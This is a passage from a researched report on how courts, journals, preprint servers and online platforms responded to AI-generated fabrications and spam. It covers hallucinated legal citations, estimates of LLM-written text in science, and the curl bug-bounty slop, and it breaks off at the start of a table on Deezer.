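Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist who teaches at HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025 to find out whether invented citations were a real problem. It grew quickly, and the table shows its size on six dates. The figures come from the database, Vaquill AI, *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* (The Decoder, a German technology site), *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026) and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

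| Date | Decisions in the database | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 129 | The Decoder |
| Mid-December 2025 | 719 | Social Science Space |
| Late January 2026 | 912 | Charlotin |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | Charlotin |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill AI |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | Robert |

Yet Charlotin has told reporters that cases are falling. The dates of the decisions are a better test of this than a running total, which rises whenever someone finds another case, however old. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, counted the American entries by year and found 11 in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 in 2026 by 27 July. Robert's worldwide figures for the first three quarters of 2026 are 462, 435 and 376, with 117 so far in the fourth.

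Robert almost certainly assigns cases to quarters by decision date. The database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November, so counting by entry date would have put at least 150 in the fourth quarter. Counting by decision date removes the contradiction. Courts dealt with far more invented material in 2026 than in 2025, but the number of decisions seems to have peaked early in the year.

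The fall is probably smaller than it looks, since Charlotin finds many decisions late. Subtracting Robert's four figures from the total leaves 944 decisions from before 2026, while the database held only 719 in mid-December 2025. Courts will have issued some of the other 225 in the last two weeks of that year, but Charlotin must have added well over a hundred older ones afterwards. The gap between the first two quarters of 2026 is only 27 decisions, and late additions could easily close it. The fourth-quarter drop looks more convincing, since the daily rate is about half that of the third, though the latest weeks are also the least complete.

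American lawyers show no clear improvement. Langham counted 256 entries for them in 2026 by late July, and Vaquill AI counted 361 by 12 October. The rate was nearly nine a week until late July and between nine and ten a week afterwards. Some later entries will be old decisions, so the true rate may have been flat or slightly down.

### What the database counts and misses

Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied, in more than a passing remark, that someone relied on material AI had invented. He also includes a few in which a party alleged the use of AI and nobody confirmed it. Most entries concern fake cases, but false quotations and misdescribed real cases count too. An entry need not involve a punishment.

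Charlotin's database therefore misses every invented citation that nobody noticed, and every one that a judge noticed but did not mention. It also covers the United States better than other countries, because American court records are easier to search. If judges became more vigilant, the count would rise even if lawyers were making no more mistakes. These weaknesses matter less for estimating the general scale of the problem, because lists compiled by different organisations are roughly the same size. In early June 2026, when the database held 1,058 American cases, UNC Law Library found 889 decisions with a warning label on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw.

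Nobody knows what share of AI-assisted filings contain invented material. The use of AI in law has grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, the law students who work at firms over the summer, used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. This growth would produce some increase in bad citations even if each user became more careful. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." In 2025, there were 524 recorded American decisions about invented material, while 633,000 civil cases were pending in US federal courts alone.

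### Who files invented citations

Most of the people involved are not lawyers. Of the 1,492 American entries in October 2026, 885 concerned pro se litigants, who represent themselves in court, and 587 concerned lawyers. Occasionally someone else is involved. For example, Fortune (2025) mentions a judge who struck testimony from a data scientist at the AI company Anthropic because it contained an error that Anthropic's own software had generated.

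In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, a Stanford analysis, Pfefferkorn looked up the firms involved in the 114 American decisions from June 2023 to early October 2025 that concerned lawyers. Solo practitioners made up half of the 129 firms and offices, and firms of 2 to 25 lawyers another 40%. The plaintiff's side was responsible in 56% of the cases and the defence in 31%. Only 34 decisions identified the AI tool, and 18 of those named a version of ChatGPT. Westlaw products came next, with six.

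Small and solo practices dominate the American legal profession, so they would lead the list even if they were no more careless than other firms. Mistakes are more likely in these practices, though, because a lawyer who works alone has nobody to check a draft and may not be able to afford a good database, which was also the problem Mata's lawyers described.

### How often ChatGPT invents cases

Charlotin attributes the recent fall largely to better models and tools. A Princeton experiment found less encouraging results for the free versions, which most people without a lawyer are likely to use. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave the same hundred or so legal drafting tasks to eight successive free versions of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations against Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database of court records.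 Early versions of GPT-4o made up far fewer citations than the GPT-3.5 models, but the rate later rose by a statistically significant amount, to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

Eight versions and a hundred tasks make about 800 documents, so a typical document contained ten citations. If each citation independently had a 6.57% chance of being false, about half the documents would contain at least one false citation. Errors probably cluster, which would lower that figure, but a user who checks nothing would still run a large risk. Newer versions also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

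The experiment ends with GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, so Charlotin could still be right about the models people used a year later. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, which found that the specialised legal research tools lawyers pay for also gave false answers between 17% and 33% of the time.

Models may be better at catching fabricated citations than at avoiding them. Liu and colleagues planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and had GPT-5 look for them using legal databases and the web. It caught every citation to a case that didn't exist and 97% of the errors that paired a real citation with the wrong case name. It caught 83% of false quotations attributed to real cases and 84% of citations to cases that didn't support the argument. It found only 18% of wrong page numbers, mainly because free databases often lack the official pagination.

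### Why a famous case did not prevent repeats

*Mata* was close to the ideal small failure that iterative deployment relies on. It cost the offenders $5,000, it was easy to understand, and newspapers around the world covered it. The programmer Simon Willison wrote at the time that the story would "inoculate" lawyers against similar mistakes. Two years later, when Charlotin's list had more than a hundred cases, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive in *AI Hallucination Cases*.

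Part of the explanation is that the people who most needed the lesson had no reason to hear it. Someone who represents himself in a dispute with a landlord may appear in court once in his life. He has probably never heard of *Mata*, has no licence to lose, and may have no access to a database to check cases in. Courts could warn him about this, but the official instructions for self-represented litigants generally did not mention AI, according to Liu and colleagues, who give New Jersey's December 2024 guide as an example. They compare this with Canada, where a free national database lets anyone look up most decisions, and a judge can reasonably expect people to use it.

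Lawyers have fewer excuses, given the news stories, ethics opinions and training courses, but Pfefferkorn found that many had not understood that AI tools can produce false results. The tools also fail in an unfamiliar way. An interviewee in *Judges AI Orders Keep Trickling In as Fake Citations Persist* points out that an ordinary database returns nothing when no case fits the search, whereas a language model may invent one.

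Exposure did not always stop lawyers from citing fabricated cases. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a mortgage appeal in which a lawyer's opening brief cited six cases that did not exist. After the other side noticed, the lawyer blamed formatting errors and cited more fake cases, then admitted "a serious error" in a reply brief that contained still more. By the end, the filings contained 23 fake citations. Pfefferkorn found that courts had called out one lawyer in four cases within 30 days.

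The punishments were often mild. Of the 50 decisions on Charlotin's list from mid-January 2026, 21 ended with a warning. By Langham's figures, courts imposed a fine or other payment in 97 of the 524 American cases of 2025, about 19%, and in 58 of the 668 cases from the first seven months of 2026, about 9%. The share of lawyers among the offenders barely changed between the two years, so a shift towards more lenient treatment of amateurs doesn't explain the drop. These figures hardly support Langham's claim that judges have lost patience.

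When courts did punish lawyers severely, dishonesty was usually involved. Vaquill AI describes a Colorado lawyer who discovered the false cases before a hearing, said nothing and then blamed an intern. The lawyer was suspended for a year and a day, with 90 days to serve. *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use* (Coale, 2026) discusses *Fletcher v. Experian*, in which the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and added that it would probably have been more lenient had she been more forthcoming. Treating candid lawyers more leniently is a sensible way to get honest answers, but lawyers who read these rulings learn mainly to own up quickly, and a careless lawyer who owns up has little to fear.

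*Mata* may still have had an effect. Without it there might have been many more cases, and Fortune reports that the vast majority of lawyers who use AI check its citations. The mistakes may also have become harder to catch, since a lawyer who has learned from *Mata* to confirm that a case exists can still misquote it. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit's remark that the problem now often appears as false quotations or statements of law.

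### Did courts need new rules?

If the purpose of a rule is to give judges the power to act, the lawyers who opposed the Fifth Circuit's proposed rule in 2024 were right. Judge Castel had already punished invented citations under the existing rules, and the Fifth Circuit did the same in *Fletcher* without the rule it had rejected.

InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов'язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026) reports that when the Tenth Circuit published its draft, its clerk, Chris Wolpert, told Reuters that lawyers already had to check their filings but the court kept seeing them fail to do so. A certificate might help prevent false citations by reminding people of this duty when they file. It is particularly useful for people without lawyers, who are bound by Rule 11 in trial courts but have probably never read it. Still, Pfefferkorn expects some lawyers to sign the certificate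 and file false citations anyway, and nobody has good evidence on how many the reminder would stop.

Opinion among lawyers may have shifted since 2024. РАПСИ's *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026) reports that the Tenth Circuit received only a few comments on its draft AI rule, whereas objections had led the Fifth Circuit to drop its own. From January 2027, anyone with access to the filings can compare a court that has the certificate with one that refused it. The comparison should use the share of filings with false citations, not the number reported, because a court with a new rule may look harder and report more of them.

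### The five dates for courts

| Date | Courts |
|---|---|
| First specific warning | December 2021 for false legal information in general; December 2022 for invented references |
| Exposure | 30 November 2022 |
| First widely reported incident | Late May 2023, the press reports of *Mata v. Avianca* |
| First formal rule | Late May or early June 2023, Judge Starr's standing order; Rule 11 already imposed a general duty to check |
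| Routine practice | Not yet reached in November 2026, when the first federal appeals court adopted a rule |

Courts adapted after an incident, although they started with a better general rule than schools had. A Texas judge set the first rule within days, but the first rule from a federal appeals court came three and a half years later. Routine practice is hard to date because careful lawyers checked their citations long before ChatGPT existed, and courts left the checking to them and their opponents. Liu and colleagues suggest that courts automatically screen documents at filing, which would catch fake cases cited by lawyers and by people representing themselves.

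## Journals and AI-written papers, in text statistics

Scientific publishers already had the kind of automatic screening that courts lack, because computer-written nonsense had embarrassed them years before ChatGPT. SCIgen, a 2005 program, generates computer science papers that look real at a glance but mean nothing. Over two years, Cyril Labbé, a computer scientist in Grenoble, catalogued computer-generated papers from more than 30 conference proceedings published between 2008 and 2013. In February 2014, Nature's *Publishers withdraw more than 120 gibberish papers* reported that Springer and the engineering society IEEE were removing them from their subscription services.

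Springer could have acted sooner. In a statement included in Retraction Watch's *Unfortunately, scientific publishing is not immune to fraud and mistakes* (2014), the company said it learned of its 16 fake papers on 11 February 2014. Thirteen months earlier, a Springer journal had published Labbé's explanation of how to detect SCIgen papers.

In response to the scandal, Springer and Labbé's university developed SciDetect, a free program that recognises text from SCIgen and similar generators. *Springer and Université Joseph Fourier release SciDetect to discover fake scientific papers* (2015) reports that the company was running it on papers in production by March 2015. The company, by then Springer Nature, announced a successor called PySciDetect in *Springer Nature and Université Grenoble Alpes release free enhanced integrity software* (2022). PySciDetect checks manuscripts when authors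 submit them, and it came out eight months before ChatGPT.

By then Labbé had helped to expose another kind of fake. *Tortured phrases* (2021), which he wrote with Guillaume Cabanac and Alexander Magazinov, describes published papers that used bizarre substitutes for standard terms, such as "work process motor" for "workflow engine". Somebody had apparently run the text through software that swaps words for synonyms, probably to hide copying from plagiarism checkers. The three collected 30 such phrases and searched for them in the full text of a large database of papers.

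In November 2022, at least one big publisher screened submissions for computer-written text, and anyone could search for tortured phrases. But these checks relied on the quirks of particular programs. ChatGPT uses standard terms such as "workflow engine", so its text would have passed. This counts against the idea that institutions learn from a weak version of a problem before they meet a strong one. Springer did learn from SCIgen, but mostly how to detect SCIgen text. Anyone in the field who reads a SCIgen paper can tell that it is nonsense, so the underlying failure was that nobody had read those papers properly, and detection software doesn't fix that.

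### The rules of early 2023

Publishers and conferences wrote rules on language models within about two months of ChatGPT's launch. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned text from language models except as part of an experiment, and the journal *Science* banned machine-written text and images altogether (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*). Under a milder rule, *Nature* refused to accept language models as authors and asked researchers to disclose any use of them.

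Soon after ChatGPT's launch, several papers credited it as an author, which caused considerable argument, according to *Delving Into PubMed Records*. Editors can easily enforce a rule against this because authors are listed at the top of a paper. They can't see whether an author has disclosed everything, so a disclosure rule depends on honesty, as does a ban on machine-written text if nobody tests for it. *Science* later dropped its ban and allowed language models if authors declared them, according to an interview published by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute.

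Liang and colleagues mention papers whose authors revealed their use of AI by leaving in "regenerate response", the label of a ChatGPT button, or a chatbot's disclaimer that it was only an AI language model. These authors had evidently not read their own manuscripts, and neither the editors nor the reviewers had noticed. Many journals required authors to disclose AI use by then, but the rules didn't make anyone responsible for checking.

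### Estimating the share of AI-written text

Vocabulary can't show whether a particular author used AI, because people write "crucial" and "delve" too. But when the vocabulary of a million papers changes abruptly, the size of the change gives a rough idea of how many authors used it.

In December 2025, for example, the word "these" appeared in 50% of the abstracts in a large sample from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) estimated from the 2018 to 2022 trend that the figure would have been 33% without AI. The excess is 17 percentage points, so at least 17% of abstracts had probably gone through a language model.

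That figure is too low, because it leaves out AI-edited abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway. Suppose that a share *h* of human-written abstracts contain the word, a share *m* of AI-assisted abstracts do, and authors used AI for a share *β* of all abstracts. The share we observe, *q*, is then a weighted average:

*q* = (1 − *β*)*h* + *βm*, which gives *β* = (*q* − *h*) / (*m* − *h*)

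We know *q* and have an estimate of *h*, but nobody can observe *m*. Since *m* can't be more than 1, *β* must be at least 0.17 / 0.67, or about 25%. The true share could be much larger. For example, if 58% of AI-assisted abstracts contain "these", then authors used AI for 68% of abstracts.

Holzwarth and colleagues get closer to the true share by replacing the single word with a large group of words that language models overuse. Nearly every AI-assisted text contains at least one of them, so *m* is close to 1 and the minimum is close to the true share. In simulations where the true share was known, their estimates were within two percentage points of it. For December 2025, their estimates are 68% for abstracts and 89% for full papers.

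The list of words comes from an earlier study of 15.1 million abstracts by Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025). They borrowed the idea from estimates of excess deaths during the COVID pandemic, which compare actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. In 2024, "delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected. Scientific vocabulary had also changed quickly in 2020 and 2021, but the excess words then were mostly about content, such as "remdesivir". Almost all of the excess words in 2024 were stylistic, which a change in research topics can't easily explain.

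Kobak and colleagues used only the simple gap, so their 13.5% estimate for 2024 is a minimum. They got nearly the same number with 291 rare words and with a separate group of ten common ones. The newer method gives 31% for abstracts from the same year, but in a different collection of papers.

Liang and colleagues had a language model produce text, counted its words, and estimated which mixture of human and machine writing best matched the papers published each month. On test mixtures they had made themselves, the error was always below 3.5 percentage points. For November 2022, before almost anyone could have used ChatGPT, the method still put the machine-written share of text in computer science at 2.4%, which roughly indicates how much of any later figure is noise.

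| Study | Papers | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobak and colleagues | 15.1 million biomedical abstracts, 2010–2024 | Abstracts that went through a language model, as a minimum | 13.5% in 2024 |
| Liang and colleagues | 1.12 million papers from two preprint servers and 15 Nature journals, 2020–September 2024 | Sentences that a model substantially changed | In September 2024, 22.5% in computer science abstracts, 8.9% in Nature journals and 7.7% in mathematics |
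| Holzwarth and colleagues | 1.19 million full biomedical papers, 2017–2025 | Papers with AI help in any section | 52% in 2024, 89% in December 2025 |

The results are less contradictory than they look, because a paper with one AI-polished paragraph can count fully in the last row and hardly at all in the second. AI use also varies within papers. In December 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues sampled random passages of equal length and estimated that 68% of those from discussion sections had AI help, compared with 32% of those from methods sections.

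Each method has a weak point. Liang's method depends on which model the researchers use and how they prompt it. Holzwarth and colleagues note that two studies of this type produced estimates of 18% and 35% for the same computer science abstracts from early 2024. Their own method depends on the trend line, which by December 2025 extended three years past the last data from before ChatGPT. Scientists may have picked up words from chatbots, which would make the estimate too high, or learned to avoid "delve", which would make it too low. Holzwarth and colleagues expect such effects to be small and slow. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, more than 70% of researchers said they used AI to help them write, which offers some support for the estimates.

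### Language help, careless use and fraud

These figures estimate how many papers had AI help, not how many involved misconduct. In 2025 an estimated 37% of papers from mainly English-speaking countries had AI help (28% in the United Kingdom), compared with 72% from other countries (85% in South Korea). Before ChatGPT, scientists in these other countries used the marker words much less often than native speakers, but by 2025 they used them about as often. We would expect this if many of them were using AI to correct their English, which most journals allow and which removes an old disadvantage. However, part of the gap in estimated AI help may not be real, since Kobak and colleagues suspect that native speakers are better at noticing and deleting the words chatbots overuse.

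"Paper mills" were selling fake papers to researchers who needed publications before ChatGPT, and language models make such fraud cheaper. Editors have more difficulty with thin papers that contain nothing false. A researcher can take a public health dataset, test one pair of variables after another with the same standard analysis, and have a model write up each result. The researcher learns little, and a reviewer still has to read each paper. Word counts can't distinguish these papers from good ones by scientists who used a model for help with English grammar.

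An invented reference is a much clearer sign of trouble. It proves that the author didn't read the source, though not fraud, because a careless but honest author can paste one in.

### Invented references in accepted papers

In January 2026, Goldman reported in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that papers at NeurIPS contained more than 100 invented citations. The company GPTZero had scanned 4,841 accepted papers (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*). GPTZero sells detection software, so it has an interest in finding problems, but anyone can look up a reference. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) traced 100 of the citations to 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned. Each paper had passed three to five expert reviewers.

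Other conferences had the same problem. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked every paper from three leading conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 contained at least one invented reference, and half of those came from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found that invented references at a major conference on computing education rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. As computing specialists, these researchers had more reason than most to know that chatbots make things up.

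*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best estimate of the overall scale of invented references. Zhao and colleagues tried to match 111 million references from 2.5 million papers to databases of real publications. Some references fail to match for innocent reasons, such as a misspelt title or an obscure source, so they measured how often this happened before ChatGPT and counted only the excess. By August 2025, 0.27% of references in PubMed Central and 1.91% of those on SSRN, a server for papers in social science and law, were invented. Assuming the trend continued to December, the four collections they studied gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

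Papers in the PubMed Central sample have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% amounts to about one invented reference for every seven papers. Some papers contain several, so fewer than one in seven are affected. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the increase came from papers in which at most a tenth of the references failed to match, rather than from a small group of papers with many unmatched references.

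Publishers had time to prepare for invented references. The steepest rise in the literature began in mid-2024, some 18 months after the first complaints about ChatGPT's made-up references, possibly because newer AI tools had started to search for sources and compile references themselves. Journals did not set up a reliable check during those 18 months of milder exposure. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 preprints (papers posted before peer review) to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

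Checking the references would have taken little work. The first automatic pass by Zhao and colleagues matched 95.1% of references, and a second round of cleaning left 1.54% unmatched. At about 44 references per paper, an editor would have to look up, on average, fewer than one reference per paper by hand. This is easier than judging whether a machine wrote the prose, and it works whichever model the author used.

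### arXiv's restrictions

arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, relies on volunteers who check submissions briefly but do not review them in full. It received 20,569 papers in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Gault (2026). Its moderators disproportionately reject papers with invented references, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references get through.

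On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would accept review articles (summaries of existing research) and position papers (arguments for an opinion) only after they had passed peer review elsewhere. The section was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and a language model can write one without any new research. 404 Media reported that arXiv described the change mainly as stricter enforcement of old rules.

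arXiv's restriction targeted only part of the problem. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Antoniak 2026) used two detection methods to test the site's reasoning, for which arXiv had given no figures. AI-written text was more common in review articles, but there are so many more papers of other kinds that they included almost six times as many AI-written papers. The rule could also halve the number of papers in some fields, such as the study of computing and society, where reviews and opinion papers are normal.

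arXiv added more rules in 2026. From January, new authors needed an endorsement from an established one. Previously, an academic email address had been enough. In May, arXiv introduced a one-year ban for authors who leave "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a model's output. CERN Courier (2026) calls this a "one-strike rule". 404 Media quotes examples of such evidence from Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, including invented references and a chatbot's offer to make further changes. After the ban, arXiv will take an author's papers only once they have passed peer review.

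This ban is better designed than the disclosure rules of 2023 because it punishes something a moderator can prove and still allows honest use of AI. But Tay, a librarian, points out that Dietterich announced it in a thread on X, not on a formal arXiv page. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026), specialists in research integrity welcomed the ban but warned that arXiv might be unable to enforce it at scale.

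In October 2026 arXiv therefore capped submissions, and each researcher may now submit two papers a month and have three under consideration at once. Dietterich said that a fairly small group of authors was taking up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time. Submissions nevertheless reached a record 42,152 that month, about 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge the cap, and most researchers never came near two papers a month. The cap may save moderators time on the most prolific submitters without reducing the total. A team can also still divide its submissions among its members.

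### A rule with a detector behind it

In 2026, NeurIPS adopted a stricter policy for its position papers. The chairs required authors to write the papers themselves, use AI only for copy-editing and similar changes, and declare how they had used it. They then ran all 969 submissions through Pangram, a commercial detector that splits a text into passages and classifies each one (NeurIPS, 2026). It flagged every passage in 28.2% of the papers.

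The chairs checked this number in three ways. They tested 159 papers from 2022, before ChatGPT, and fewer than half of the passages in each paper were flagged. They reran the submissions with shorter passages, so that a single AI-written paragraph would not affect how the text around it was classified. They also took ten human-written passages and had a model proofread some, rewrite others and compose new ones. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden versions and none of the clearly permitted ones, although ten passages is a small test.

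The chairs rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of the total, without review. Of these, 22 had lower scores, but their authors had denied using AI or declared nothing. For another 123 papers, the chairs gave authors a chance to prove with saved drafts that the ideas came before the AI's edits. The chairs concluded that declarations alone were not enough with so many apparent violations.

Accusing students on the basis of a detector's score is risky partly because most of them are honest. The risk was lower here because a large share of papers broke the rule and audits had put Pangram's false alarms below 0.1%. Even if the real rate were ten times higher, about seven of the 301 papers that faced action would have been wrongly flagged. Papers are harder to judge when authors drafted them in their own language and had a model translate them, or rewrote the same paragraph back and forth with a chatbot.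 The chairs classed both uses as borderline and admitted that some such cases would remain.

They acted in one small track of one conference, and the main NeurIPS programme has a different policy on AI. The approach also depends on detectors keeping up with models, which SciDetect failed to do. Saved drafts are safer evidence because they record how somebody wrote the paper, whichever model was involved, but they take time to read.

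### AI-written peer reviews

Liang and colleagues mention a growing number of reports that some reviewers also hand their work to a language model. This could do more damage than when an author does it, since journals rely on reviewers to notice what the author missed. A reviewer who pastes a manuscript into a public chatbot may also disclose unpublished work. NeurIPS made reviewers of position papers promise not to write their reviews with AI, citing confidentiality. Reviewers who broke the promise could lose any paper they had submitted to the same track. The chairs announced no test of the reviews comparable to the one they ran on the papers, so the rule still depends on reviewers' honesty.

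Holzwarth and colleagues cite evidence that language models have increased submissions and made reviewing faster. Faster reviews are welcome if reviewers use the model only to tidy their notes. If the model replaces reading the paper, reviewers repeat the failure that let SCIgen papers into print, and editors have much less reason to suspect a problem when both the paper and the report are fluent.

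### The five dates for journals

| Date | Journals, conferences and preprint servers |
|---|---|
| First specific warning | February 2014 for computer-written papers, from the SCIgen scandal; 2021 for language models, from Dehouche; December 2022 for invented references |
| Exposure | 30 November 2022 |
| First widely reported incident | Early 2023, when papers credited ChatGPT as an author; January 2026 for invented references in accepted papers |
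| First formal rule | Early 2023, at ICML, *Science* and *Nature* |
| Routine practice | Not yet reached in November 2026 for checks on text or references |

Rules on AI authorship arrived at about the same time as the first incidents, and they worked. Publishers also had general rules about AI three years before the press reported on invented references, but even after the reports they had no routine practice for dealing with such references. This failure was more serious because the references had already been accumulating in print for about two years when the story broke.

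## Platforms and bot spam, in operators' own records

Before ChatGPT, publishers had faced one scandal over computer-written text, while online platforms had dealt with junk every day for decades. Platforms already had spam filters, limits on how often an account could post, and checks on new accounts. Wikipedia's administrators could delete plain vandalism without discussion. HackerOne, a website where outsiders report security flaws to software makers, marked down people who sent in false reports. Brundage and colleagues had also warned platforms directly in 2018.

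This experience made platforms quicker than schools, courts or journals, but much of it concerned bots, which let a few people run many accounts or post faster than anyone can type. The first floods of machine-written text seem to have come largely from ordinary people who each pasted in a few items by hand, and limits on posting speed don't catch an account that posts twice a day.

### Stack Overflow and Clarkesworld

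Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, banned text from ChatGPT within days of the chatbot's launch. Many people had already posted thousands of ChatGPT answers, the moderators said, according to The Decoder. The answers looked convincing, so somebody who knew the subject had to read each one closely to find the mistakes. VICE's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* quotes the moderators' complaint that "the average rate of getting correct answers from ChatGPT is too low".

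*Unraveling the Impact* compares how posts changed on Stack Overflow after the ban with how they changed on Reddit, so that any trend common to both sites cancels out. Stack Overflow's users started to write their answers differently. But the paper looks at language and votes, which can't show how many machine-written answers got past the moderators. Reddit is also an imperfect comparison, because people could have posted their ChatGPT answers there instead.

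Clarkesworld, an American science fiction and fantasy magazine, accepted stories from anyone at any time and paid by the word. Its editor, Neil Clarke, had received plagiarised stories since early in the pandemic, some disguised with rewording software. He banned the senders, who were few enough to be only a nuisance. According to Fast Company Middle East (2023), Clarke banned fewer than 25 people a month before October 2022, 50 in December and almost 120 in January. NPR Illinois' *A sci-fi magazine has cut off submissions* (2023) reported that by noon on 20 February 2023, the magazine had received 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones that month. More than 50 submissions had arrived that morning, and Clarke stopped accepting new ones.

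Clarke could recognise most of the machine-written stories, but somebody had to open every one, and their number was growing quickly. In *A Concerning Trend*, Clarke (2023) rejected detection software because it missed some machine-written text, flagged some human writing, and cost more than short-fiction magazines could afford. One company that sold detection software was also selling authors a tool to avoid detection.

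He expected magazines to open for shorter periods, invite only authors they knew, demand more personal details or block whole regions, and he worried about how this would affect new and foreign writers. Some of this happened. Wild House Publishing (2026), a small press, recalls that *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction* closed its online submissions for the same reason a few months later, that many others followed, and that editors turned to writers they already trusted. It gives no count of the closures, so it doesn't show how many new writers lost their chance.

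### The curl bug bounty

curl is a free program that transfers data over the internet, and its founder, Daniel Stenberg, puts the number of installations at perhaps 30 billion. From April 2019 the project paid a "bug bounty", a reward for each security flaw that an outsider reported and the developers confirmed. Many reports were wrong even then. In 2022 Stenberg counted 129 over the previous two years, of which 17 were real. He could usually dismiss the bad ones quickly.

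AI-written reports took longer to dismiss. On 28 December 2023, a user with a decent reputation on HackerOne submitted a report in clear English that described a flaw and proposed a fix. Stenberg read the code three times, found no flaw and asked for details. The user replied with one invented detail after another, and Stenberg closed the report that afternoon.

Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that only about 5% of that year's reports were genuine, down from more than 15% in earlier years. He classed about 20% as "AI slop", meaning careless machine-written text. The slop he identified explains only part of the fall, because if the other 80% had been as good as before, about 12% of all reports would still have been genuine. Stenberg suspected that AI had also misled many reporters who hid their use of it, and thought earlier researchers might already have found the easy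 flaws.

Every report took three or four volunteers and staff at least half an hour each, and sometimes three hours. With only 5% of reports describing real flaws, the team had to read 20 reports to find one, which took at least 30 person-hours. At 15%, it would have taken about ten.

The project tried other defences first. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, Stenberg added a form that asked people to declare whether they had used AI. Three or four did, and then people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because anyone could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked a little. On 31 January 2026 the project ended the bounty, after paying more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws.

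Reports then fell sharply, according to *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026). But the project had moved from HackerOne to another site on the same day, so the move may have caused some of the drop. Stenberg suspected that the money had attracted the slop. However, he also noted that other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, had seen no meaningful rise in reports over the previous year, which suggests that money was not the whole explanation.

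The curl project returned to HackerOne in March 2026, still without rewards, and the reports soon became more numerous and much better. When somebody asked what curl had done to improve them, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". In *The pressure*, he described more than one report a day, double the 2025 rate, and a record number of confirmed flaws. His team's problem was now a backlog of real flaws rather than spam. In this case, stronger AI tools did more to reduce the slop than any defence the project had built.

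### Amazon and Wikipedia

Amazon lets anyone publish an e-book through its Kindle Direct Publishing service. In September 2023 it began requiring authors to disclose AI-generated text, images and translations, according to the Authors Guild (2023). Later that month it limited each user to three new titles a day. Publishers Weekly reported that Amazon told users it had not "seen a spike in our publishing numbers" and was acting to prevent abuse.

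If that is true, this is a rare case of a platform that acted before the flood, although ten months after ChatGPT's launch. Gizmodo's *Amazon Restricts Authors to Self-Publishing Three Books a Day* reports that Amazon already had a higher limit, whose size it wouldn't disclose. The new limit still allows 1,095 books a year, so it can stop only people who publish in very large volumes.

Wikipedia normally requires a seven-day discussion before deleting an article, with exceptions for vandalism and plain advertising. In August 2025 its editors added another exception for articles that only a language model could plausibly have written and that no person had properly reviewed. One sign is a phrase the chatbot addressed to its user, such as "Here is your article about", according to heise's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy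 Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes the reasoning that bogus content is a problem "if we don't have a way to delete it just as quickly".

This catches only the most careless users, since anybody who reads the text once will remove the phrase. Wikipedia has since gone further. Under *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content*, editors may undo the changes of anyone with an established history of using AI, without reviewing each one. Anyone who wants a passage back has to check its sources, decide whether it belongs in the article and rewrite it where necessary. This moves the work of checking from the people who receive the text to the people who want to keep it. Good contributions disappear along with the bad ones unless somebody does that work.

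### AI-made music on Deezer

The French music streaming service Deezer has counted fully AI-made tracks since January 2025, so its figures show how quickly the number of such tracks can grow. The figures come from Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026), its later *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), a September 2025 release and a November 2025 filing. ChannelNews' *AI Music Floods Streaming Platforms* (2026) and TechCentral.ie (2026) add figures for two more dates. The fourth column is calculated from the second and third.

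| Date | AI-made tracks a day | Share of all new tracks | Other new tracks a day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 | Deezer |
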